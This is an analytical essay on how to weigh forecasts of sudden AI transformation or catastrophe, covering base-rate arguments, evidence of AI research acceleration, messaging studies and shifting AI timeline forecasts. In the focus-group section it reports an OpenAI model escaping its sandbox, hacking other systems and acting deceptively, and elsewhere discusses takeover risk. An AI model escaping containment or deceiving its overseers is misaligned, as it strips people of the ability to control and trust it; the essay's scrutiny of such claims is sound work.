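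The principle applies equally to people who are calm about AI. Someone who has just failed a test on exponential growth has an independent reason to distrust their intuitions about sudden progress, and so does an investor whose fortune depends on AI companies.

### Warnings from outside the movement

The charge of a shared pedigree is strongest if everyone who fears an AI catastrophe learned the fear from the same small circle, because their numbers would then add little evidence. Warnings from people who reached the conclusion separately would count for more. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control, decades before there were online forums about AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton, who spent most of his career making neural networks work, began to warn the public about them in 2023.

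Andreessen acknowledges that some of the "true believers" helped invent the technology. He suggests that they are exaggerating its dangers to boast about its importance, as he thinks Robert Oppenheimer did with the atomic bomb. This may be true of some. But if critics attribute outsiders' warnings to ignorance or delusion and insiders' warnings to vanity, no warning could count as evidence.

A more surprising warning came from China in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay said that the most advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. This warning is hard to blame on the Californian cults that Andreessen describes. It is weaker evidence against a shared origin, because Chinese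 writers can read the same research as everyone else, and the phrase "intelligence explosion" goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. A critic who traces every hope of total change to Revelation probably wouldn't exempt communists either, since Jones counts Engels's hopes for a final crisis and an ideal society as secular apocalyptic thought. The essay would be much stronger evidence if its claim about escaping constraints rested on tests that Chinese researchers had designed and run themselves.

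## Should a claim that the world is about to change completely start with a low probability?

A claim that the world will change completely within ten years should start with a low probability, but that could mean 1 in 30,000 or 1 in 20, depending on what a listener counts. Even if nobody had ever wrongly predicted the end of the world, a listener could still ask why such a rare event should happen now rather than at some other time.

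### One period out of thousands

The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, borrows an idea from cosmology. Cosmologists assume that humans have no privileged place in the universe, and deBoer wants people who write about AI to assume that we have no privileged time either. He takes the human species to be 250,000 years old and grants it another 50,000 years. Someone who lives to 100 is then alive for

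100 / 300,000 ≈ 0.033%

of human history, or 1 part in 3,000. (DeBoer wrote 0.33 percent, a slip that makes his own case look weaker.) By the same reasoning, a given ten years would have a chance of 1 in 30,000. DeBoer adds that people see everything from their own point of view, so they easily come to believe that their own time is special. He allows that it might be, but he wants extraordinary evidence.

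The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) made a more careful version of the argument in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* Many people who cared about the very long-run future seemed to put the probability that this century is the most influential ever above 10 percent, and often above 30 percent. MacAskill thought that was much too high. He defines "influential" narrowly, as how much good people can do by spending their resources directly instead of investing them. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his later paper, a dollar that grows by 5 percent a year becomes about $17,000 in 200 years, so anyone who expects equally good opportunities later has a reason to wait.

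*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2022) gives two arguments against the claim that ours is the most influential century. First, if civilization may last a very long time, any particular century is extremely unlikely to be the most influential, and the evidence for ours isn't strong enough to overcome that. Second, people's ability to influence events has been growing, and if it continues to grow, later centuries will surpass this one. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, a forum post about the paper, criticizes MacAskill for not saying how low his probability is before or after he considers the evidence. The table uses invented lengths for civilization to show how strong the evidence would have to be to overcome a low starting probability.

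| Centuries in all | Starting probability of each | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.033% | about 330 | about 1,300 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | about 1,100 | about 4,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 110,000 | about 430,000 |

These ratios are large but plausible. An ordinary household smoke alarm can have a ratio of 90, and two alarms that worked independently would have a combined ratio of 8,100, enough for either of the top two rows. But arguments about the course of history are rarely that reliable or independent of each other.

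MacAskill's conclusion also doesn't transfer directly to the AI argument, because only one century can be the most influential, but several can bring enormous changes. Farming and industry each transformed human life, and AI could do so again without making this the most influential century. A century of huge upheaval that nobody was able to steer would not even count as influential by MacAskill's definition.

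Extinction is different because it can happen only once. But here the calculation has another problem because it assumes a long future. DeBoer's 300,000 years include 50,000 that haven't happened yet, and nearly all the centuries in the bottom row of the table lie in the future. Someone who predicts extinction disputes that those centuries will come. A long future may be reasonable to expect, but a critic has to argue for it rather than just build it into the denominator.

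### Years, people or growth

DeBoer named Scott Alexander among the people who violate his principle, and Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He agrees that counting years is right for asteroid strikes, which are as likely in one century as in another. But he argues that it is wrong for events that depend on how many people are alive. About 7 percent of all the humans who have ever lived are alive today, so there is roughly a 7 percent chance that the greatest playwright in history is alive too. He thinks counting years is badly wrong for nuclear weapons or AI, because they depend on technology, and nobody could have built a hydrogen bomb in 184,500 BC.

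Alexander measures technological progress by the size of the world economy, which grew from about $40 trillion a year to $120 trillion during the roughly four decades of deBoer's life. In absolute terms, two-thirds of all growth therefore happened in that time. Alexander thinks it is fairer to count proportional growth, so that a doubling in the ancient world matters as much as a doubling today, which puts the share at about 20 percent. DeBoer objected that progress slowed down around 1970. Alexander repeats the estimate with total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital. This measure does show a slowdown, but the share is still about 15 percent.

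The 20 percent depends heavily on where the count begins. A tripling is about 1.6 doublings, so if it makes up a fifth of the total, the economy has doubled only about eight times. That puts the starting point at roughly $500 billion, around the size of the world economy in 1500. If the count begins instead with the first farmers, perhaps 4 million people who each produced about $1,000 worth of goods a year, the economy has doubled about 15 times. DeBoer's lifetime then accounts for 11 percent of the doublings. The table applies each way of counting to a ten-year period.

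| What one counts | Total | Share that falls in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 300,000 | 0.003% |
| Births | About 115 billion | About 1% |
| Economic doublings since the first farmers | About 15 | About 2.5% |
| Economic doublings since about 1500 | About 8 | About 5% |

The bottom row is more than a thousand times the top one, and the AI argument belongs near the bottom, because it concerns a technology. But these figures are shares of history so far, and it takes a further step to turn them into a forecast. Alexander borrows a definition from the economist Robin Hanson, who counts a singularity as an economic change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such a change has happened twice. With 15 percent of technological progress in one lifetime, Alexander doubles the figure and gets a chance of about 30 percent that another comes in a lifetime like deBoer's. (The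 chance that at least one of two such events falls in the period is 1 − 0.85², or about 28 percent.)

Two cases are very few to base a rate on, and someone else might have included the invention of writing or left out farming because it spread over thousands of years. Alexander is also estimating the chance of a great technological change, which could be a change for the better. He is much less sure about catastrophe. He points out that if the world ended tomorrow, 7 percent of all humans would have been right to expect the end in their lifetimes, so being among them wouldn't be a ridiculous coincidence, but he admits that this isn't the probability that the world will end.

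His argument is loosely based on one by Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a book on existential risk. In a reply to MacAskill's 2019 post, Ord objected to spreading probability evenly over every century that might ever exist. Some events are more likely to come early, if only because the first occurrence rules out later ones. Laplace's rule, which gave 1 in 202 for the list of failed prophecies, is one way to allow for this, because its answer doesn't depend on how many periods may follow. For 2,500 past centuries without the event, the answer is 1 in 2,502. If each period instead contains as many people as are alive today, there have been about 13 earlier ones, and the answer is 1 in 15. Ord's approach removes the millions of future centuries from the calculation, but the answer still depends heavily on whether periods are measured in years or people.

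### When the Copernican principle predicts doom

If we are typical humans, we are probably not among the first 5 percent who will ever be born. About 115 billion people have been born so far, so at most 2.2 trillion more would follow, which would take 17,000 years at today's rate of about 130 million births a year. This is a version of the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in the 1980s. Like deBoer's argument, it assumes that we have no special position, and it concludes that humanity won't last very long.

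In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defended this kind of reasoning with his own birthday, which falls on the 311th day of the year. If he didn't know how long a year was and assumed he was born about halfway through one, he would guess that it lasts 622 days, which is wrong but not ridiculous. A reader replied that the method gives incompatible answers for humanity, depending on whether one counts births or years. If we are probably not in the first 5 percent of human years, our species could last almost 5 million more years, nearly 300 times as long as the estimate from births.

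Another reader quoted the physicist Sean Carroll, who thinks this reasoning could work only if every generation were much like the one before, but "no era in modern human history is the same as the next era". That objection is as good against deBoer's argument as it is against the doomsday argument, because he can treat our century as a random draw from 3,000 only if he ignores everything that distinguishes it from the others.

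### An economy that can't keep growing like this

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that the present is already very unusual. The world economy has recently grown by a few percent a year, which seems normal to people who have known nothing else but is far faster than in almost all of history. At 2 percent a year, the economy doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be about 10<sup>70</sup> times as large as now. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, so each atom would have to support an economy the size of today's world economy. Growth has to slow down long before then, or some explosion or collapse has to end it.

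This answers the view that steady growth is the modest, unremarkable forecast. Our few centuries of fast growth would stand out on a graph of human history even if nothing else dramatic ever happened. But the argument is only weak evidence that the change will come soon. If steady growth is equally likely to end at any time in the next 8,200 years, the chance that it ends in the next century is about 1.2 percent. That is 36 times deBoer's figure, but it is still small. Growth could also fade gradually until the economy was barely changing, and deBoer believes that such a slowdown started half a century ago. To get from an unusual period to an explosive one, Karnofsky needs a separate argument about AI, which he makes elsewhere in the same series.

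The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI progress would become explosive. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that research usually gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. For example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. If improvements to AI become harder to find at a similar rate, AI systems could do a lot of research without progress speeding up. Developers may be able to compensate by running many more copies of an AI researcher. Whether that is enough depends on how fast the difficulty rises, which can't be estimated from the age of the human species or the number of people in it.

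### Dangerous now, safe later?

Thorstad has also criticized the "time of perils" view, which says that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through the next few centuries. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), Thorstad shows how much depends on the second half of this claim. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is

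0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4.

Removing all the risk from this century would raise the expected number of centuries from 4 to 5. With a risk of 1 percent per century, it would raise the number from 99 to 100, which is also a gain of one century. The benefit becomes enormous only if later centuries are much safer. If the risk is 20 percent now but 0.1 percent in every later century, removing this century's risk raises the expected number from 800 to 1,000.

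Proponents of the time of perils view have suggested that risk will fall because people will become wiser, or because they will settle other planets and no longer be vulnerable to a single disaster. Thorstad finds such reasons too weak to support such a large and lasting fall in risk. Other planets would offer good protection against an asteroid, but perhaps not against a hostile AI system that can build rockets. Some people expect a well-behaved superintelligence to reduce the risk, which would make the view depend on something very like the perfect age of millenarian belief.

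None of this shows that the risk is low today. Thorstad argues against the idea that reducing it has astronomical value. Someone who hears that AI may kill everyone within ten years has good reason to worry, whether or not the year 3000 will be safe. A high risk today does imply that our time is unusual compared with the past, since humanity could hardly have survived 2,500 centuries with a 20 percent risk of extinction in each. But this difference is easy to explain, because earlier people had no technology that could have killed everyone.

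### Is AI progress speeding up?

One of deBoer's readers, thinking of nuclear weapons, compared his argument to calculating the odds of a plane crash from the record of all flights "ignoring the fact that a *wing just came off*". For the AI argument, the most relevant question is whether progress has begun to speed up as AI systems take over AI research, and the findings from late 2026 are mixed.

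Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to reward good answers and successful actions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

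This jump may have an ordinary cause, even though it looks like the discontinuity that the AI argument predicts. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its first big success came around March 2026, when two years of research produced results at once. Catching up in this way causes a sudden jump, but a company can't repeat it every year. The jump could also be partly an artifact. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Ord suspects the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI made its measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

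Loss also leaves out much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capabilities and GPT-4o only 127. Loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became far more capable. The slow fall in loss before 2026 therefore understates how fast AI was improving, and the sevenfold figure overstates how much AI progress as a whole has sped up.

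Direct measures of capability suggest a smaller change. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread, that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, we don't need to suppose that AI is repeatedly accelerating its own development. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found an acceleration around when reasoning models arrived. But it found none on a test that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools, perhaps because developers hadn't been training for those conditions.

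The clearest evidence against a self-reinforcing acceleration comes from Google, which would be well placed to see one. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had begun to automate some parts of the work. A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He meant AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug the next ones.

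The two statements are less contradictory than they sound. If coding takes up a fifth of a project and AI makes it five times as fast, the project takes 84 percent as long as before, which is a real benefit but far from an explosion. The lab's incentives also differ, since it has to justify releasing a model in its safety report, while an interview is a chance to impress customers and investors.

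At least one forecast falls well within the ten years of the AI argument. METR's *Notes* include a simple eight-parameter model from February 2026 in which AI does 99 percent of AI research by about 2032. A listener who thinks that is much too early, and whose own median date is 2050, can still give the milestone a 20 percent chance by 2036. That is far higher than any ten-year probability obtained by counting years, births or doublings.

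A rough calculation shows that the newest findings should change a listener's mind only slightly. Suppose the sharp fall in loss is three times as likely if an abrupt change is coming within ten years as if it isn't, and Google's report is half as likely. Both numbers are guesses. If the two findings are independent, together they multiply the odds of an abrupt change by 1.5. A listener who started at 5 percent would rise to about 7 percent, and one who started at 1 in 30,000 would rise to 1 in 20,000.

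A much bigger correction comes from the undisputed fact that computers exist now and didn't for most of human history. DeBoer's calculation gives equal weight to 25,000 past decades in which AI could hardly have changed anything. Without them, his assumptions leave 5,000 future decades, so each gets a probability of 1 in 5,000 even if the change is as likely in the year 40,000 as in the next ten years. The change is surely more likely to come within a few generations of the first capable machines, if it comes at all. A listener who accepts this would already assign a much higher probability than deBoer's before reading any news about pretraining loss.

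### What to discount in advance

A listener can reasonably discount a short deadline before hearing any details. Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a new industrial revolution within 80 years, but has no idea when it would come, should put the chance of it coming in the next ten years at only about 4 percent. The discount should be larger if the speaker says the change will take months, because farming and industry both took generations to transform the world. Claims that this is the most important century of all, or that perfect safety will follow, deserve a further discount.

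The discount applies only to the parts of the argument about timing and speed. Whether developers can reliably give an AI system the goals they intend is a question about training methods, and the answer doesn't depend on how long humanity has existed. A listener who already starts with a low probability because so many prophecies have failed also shouldn't lower it again because living at a special time is unlikely, since that would count the rarity of dramatic changes twice.

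A low starting probability for upheaval supports some calm forecasts but not all of them. An official can reasonably plan for 2 percent growth over the next decade. But a skeptic who says that machines will never do most intellectual work is making a claim about the whole future, and needs evidence for it just as a preacher predicting the apocalypse does.

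## Does it help or harm to state the AI risk case in stark terms?

People who believe that AI could kill everyone disagree about whether to say so that starkly. Some think that hedging misleads listeners and makes a speaker look evasive. Others think that talk of extinction loses most audiences, and that campaigners should start with AI's effects on jobs and children. The available message tests favor jobs and children for winning support, but they didn't measure whether listeners ended up with accurate beliefs. Stark claims are also riskier when they name a date, because the date can pass without the predicted disaster.

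### The case for bluntness

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) urged people who work on AI policy to say what they actually believe, "loudly and often". He argues that listeners pick up social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief encourages others to treat it as shameful. He also thinks that modest proposals make great fears hard to believe, because someone who really expected everyone to die would ask companies for more than an annual report.

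Soares's example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required roughly that. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. A friend of Soares who helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial and might have survived with weaker terms. Soares pointed instead to politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who talked about AI regulation as a burden on a normal industry or a benefit to its largest firms. He thought they had never understood that the bill was about extinction. He admits that the episode fits both interpretations.

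Soares puts more weight on how *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was received before publication. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But he also reports that few of the celebrities they emailed replied, and that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. The endorsements show that some influential people will take a blunt message seriously once they agree to read it, but they are little evidence about people who would never open the book.

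Soares explains in a footnote to the essay that by "cowardice" he means content, not tone, and that arrogance can cause a backlash. By that standard, the engineer's telling of the AI argument is as courageous as the preacher's, since both end with extinction. But elsewhere Soares recommends acting as if the danger were obvious, which is advice about manner. Confidence can persuade people whether or not it is justified, and it can leave a doubtful listener with no comfortable way to object.

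The book's title caused a similar dispute. Raemon (2025), in *The title is reasonable*, answered readers who thought Yudkowsky and Soares had violated a norm of good collective reasoning by choosing it. Raemon thinks the title is probably true, though with less confidence than they have, and considers their confidence reasonable given what they know and believe. This defense depends on Yudkowsky and Soares believing the title. A speaker who considers extinction 60 percent likely but says only that AI "may pose risks" will leave most listeners with a much lower estimate, while one who considers it 10 percent likely would mislead people just as badly by repeating the title. The advice to say what you believe therefore supports stark words from some speakers and milder ones from others.

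The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is starker than even their own thesis, which is about superintelligence built with methods like today's. Someone who sees only the cover could conclude that they think no safe method is possible.

### Jobs and children first

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a November 2025 paper from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, takes the opposite view. It accepts that the existential risk is real but argues that most people can't engage with it because they avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to compare with an AI takeover. The paper recommends talking about harms that people can easily imagine happening to themselves or their families.

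The paper suggests that much of the population may be constitutionally unable to engage with AI risk, which is bleaker than the polls it cites, where around 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Its claim that reminders of death make people dismiss a message also fits poorly with research showing that frightening messages usually motivate people.

The paper's main new evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. The team wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential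 risk came fourth of six.

This method is good at ranking messages because it prevents people from calling everything compelling. But it measures only relative appeal, so a message can finish last and still persuade people. Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could write about extinction. One message about a chatbot therapist did so badly that it pulled down the average for the mental health theme, which was about zero without it. The survey also didn't record whether anyone signed a petition or called a politician afterward.

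### An incident that conservatives believed

Focus groups in 2026 suggest that catastrophic risk can persuade people if a speaker connects it to something that has happened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show how they were reacting as they listened.

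The July script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August sessions, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story and reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, and many were horrified.

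The incident may not explain all of the improvement. The August script also included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. The firm doesn't say how many people took part, and focus groups are usually small. It was also looking for a narrative that wins support for safety rules, so there is reason to be cautious about its report that the opposing, optimistic script was full of weak arguments.

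Still, the change among conservatives makes sense as a response to evidence. The value of a chief executive's warning depends on how much the listener trusts the executive. An escape from a sandbox bears directly on the third and fourth premises of the AI argument, that training doesn't reliably produce the intended goals and that a system with the wrong goals may resist control. It is much weaker evidence for the fifth premise, that such a system could kill everyone. Participants also named films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* in response. The resemblance to fiction evidently didn't stop them from taking the danger seriously, though it may have led some to rely on movie scenes to imagine how a hacking incident could lead to human extinction.

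### Winning support and informing people

A campaign wants its message to win signatures. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* openly states the hope that public anger about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce larger dangers. Engagious found in July that participants supported six safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If the policies are good, a campaign might reasonably decide that it doesn't need to mention extinction.

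A message chosen this way does little to help listeners judge how dangerous AI is. Someone who learns that AI threatens office jobs learns almost nothing about whether training gives systems the intended goals. Engagious went into the research planning to raise present concerns first and then "harness that credibility to introduce catastrophic risks". But a speaker who is right about jobs could easily be wrong about extinction, so listeners who trust the second claim because of the first are making a mistake, even if the second claim is true.

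Stating the risk bluntly has an advantage, because people can object to a claim only if they hear it. Soares's worry about seeming "fishy" also applies to a campaign that talks about children when its leaders mainly fear extinction, since an audience that finds out may doubt both messages. But blunt speakers can leave out the premises behind their claims as easily as cautious ones can. In the studies described earlier, the stark headlines and the Harvard lecture made audiences a little more worried, but neither study could show that the added worry was accurate.

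Neither message test compared good reasons with bad ones, so a frightening but false claim about jobs might have ranked first if it had been among the 18 messages.

### What a false alarm costs

Weather forecasters have more experience with false alarms than people who warn about AI. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that expected deaths from American tornadoes were 12 to 29 percent higher in areas where the share of earlier warnings that had proved false was one standard deviation higher. People seem to take shelter less readily after several false warnings. The evidence from hurricanes is more reassuring. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents of South Carolina after two hurricanes in 1996 prompted evacuation orders there but struck North Carolina instead. They found little sign that the first false alarm had made people ignore the second order.

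Stating probabilities may make people more willing to act on warnings that are sometimes wrong. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice. When the forecast also gave the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions. A false alarm presumably does less damage if the forecaster had said there was a 40 percent chance of ice.

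These people received many warnings and soon saw how each one turned out. Warnings about the end of civilization are rarer and take decades to test. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 predictions of climate apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), the dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and all 48 were wrong. Fischbeck thought it made matters worse that many were stated without uncertainty about the date. On average, predictions made before 2000 put the disaster 22 years away, and later ones put it 21 years away.

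Rode and Fischbeck argue that such forecasts are counterproductive. This is plausible, but they collected predictions and did not run an experiment on listeners. People also often confuse the predicted date of a disaster with the deadline for preventing it. "The cities will drown by 2020" is false if the cities are dry in 2021. "We have until 2020 to prevent the cities from drowning" may still be true in 2021, because the flood would come later.

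An honest forecaster can keep pushing back the predicted date of a disaster, even though this sounds like making excuses. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, however long people have already waited. The date by which it is as likely as not to have happened is then always between six and seven years away, so a forecaster who believes this will announce a later date every January without having changed their mind. Listeners can still catch a mistake, because a 10 percent yearly chance leaves only a 12 percent chance of 20 years passing without the event. If that happens, they should suspect that the real yearly chance is lower.

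### Dates from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has publicly revised its dates so often that its record is a good test case. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes people losing control of AI around the end of 2027. That year was closer to a mode, the single most likely value, but many readers took it as a prediction that the event would happen then. A median is the date by which an event has a 50 percent chance of having happened. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 percent chance and gives 2028 and 2029 15 percent each, with the rest spread over later years, the mode is 2027 and the median is the end of 2029. The same forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the event won't happen in 2027.

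Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the team had tried to choose the most likely option for each major question, then filled in details that were individually improbable. They gave the AI's exact goals perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right. In *Comments on "AI 2027"* (2025), written within days of the scenario's publication, Randaly objected that the name was odd because its authors' median dates for a superhuman programmer were 2028, 2030 and 2033. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms noted that a smooth story leaves out wars, scandals and other surprises, most of which would slow things down. He predicted that the scenario would look too fast in hindsight, and wished its authors had said so more prominently.

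The table gives median forecasts by Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, of when AI will match top experts at virtually all mental work. Most come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April 2026 figures are approximate because the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says only that both medians moved earlier by about a year and a half.

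| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* appears | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Around the start of 2026, newspapers reported the move to later dates. *Inc.* ran a headline that began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", but Kokotajlo had not predicted that. Several outlets compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. The group complained about these errors but conceded that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

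In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They judged that events were unfolding 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers was now November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave that milestone a 10 percent chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of arriving after October 2070.

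Less than three months later, their dates moved much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without its AI ones, would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Its main reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI.

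The new forecast is less certain than it looks. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Several simple calculations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but their agreement is weak confirmation because they all extrapolated from the same recent acceleration. If progress returns to its earlier pace, most of these dates will be wrong.

In this case the misleading wording came from the post itself, not the newspapers. Its subtitle, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, leaves out the condition about a slowdown and most of the uncertainty, and "after all" encourages the idea that the group had firmly predicted 2027 in the first place.

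### Honest updating or a moving date?

A prophet whose date has failed and a forecaster with new evidence both announce a new date. One way to tell them apart is by when they changed it. William Miller's followers reinterpreted his date only after it had failed, and nobody could check the new interpretation. The AI Futures Project made all its revisions before the end of 2027, and it still predicts events that outsiders can observe.

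The direction of the changes is also informative, because someone protecting a failed prophecy moves the date later, while someone responding to evidence may move it either way. Forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, because if they could, they should already have made it. Kokotajlo's record looks mixed by this standard. His median moved from about 2070 to 2027 in less than five years, never moving later. It then moved later four times between January 2025 and January 2026, by about three and a half years in total. A critic who looked only at that year could reasonably have suspected him of postponing. His median has since moved earlier.

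Giving reasons that other people can check is better evidence of honesty than revising forecasts in both directions, since someone who follows the current mood will also revise both ways. In April the group cited faster growth in the length of programming tasks that AI could complete. In November it admitted that its most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance to the acceleration METR reported, and it listed possible explanations for the failure. The admission is candid, but it is also a reason to trust the group's models less, including the revised version.

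The sternest test comes when a deadline passes. Suppose that a listener can't decide whether to trust the AI Futures Project, which we can imagine gives its superhuman researcher a 65 percent chance of arriving in 2027, or a skeptic who gives it 5 percent. If the year ends without one, the listener's credence that the group is the better guide should fall from 50 percent to

0.35 / (0.35 + 0.95) ≈ 27%.

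If one arrives, it should rise to about 93 percent. A miss would therefore damage the group's credibility without destroying it, whereas a prophet who had been certain of 2027 would lose all of it. But the forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so the group should say in advance what would count as one. Otherwise its members could attribute almost any delay to some new regulation.

Listeners who automatically discount forecasts of rapid AI progress can also be wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone, including Todd, had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. Company leaders mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and what they predicted within six months tended to take between six and eighteen.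 This record is short and covers what AI can do, not whether it will cause a catastrophe.

### What Paul Christiano said

Kokotajlo's trouble with the newspapers shows how easily a stark forecast can lose its qualifications. The Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026, let us compare a speaker's words with several headlines. The speaker was Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening. Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals without people being able to stop them. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die. If development continued as fast as possible, he put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip".

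The opening doesn't support Wells's subheading, "AI will probably kill most of us". It gives even odds of a takeover if nobody slows down, and then a further chance that many people die. If that further chance were 60 percent, the chance of both would be 30 percent. Christiano came closer to the subheading when he told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. But the most likely cause needn't be probable. If AI accounted for 30 percent of future deaths in that room and no other cause accounted for more than 20 percent, AI would be the most common cause, but most people would still die of something else.

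Other outlets changed less. In *'Sock puppets'*, the *Forbes Australia* journalist Shivaune Field (2026) quoted the key sentence accurately, but under a headline about a "three-year alarm bell". That phrase suggests a countdown, whereas Christiano had described a period of high risk and said that some of the risk lay in the next six to twelve months. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) kept the condition in its full headline, which ended "to Take Proactive Steps", so an accurate headline can fit on one line. But the headline put the responsibility on the labs, whereas in Toronto Christiano had hoped that governments would slow development.

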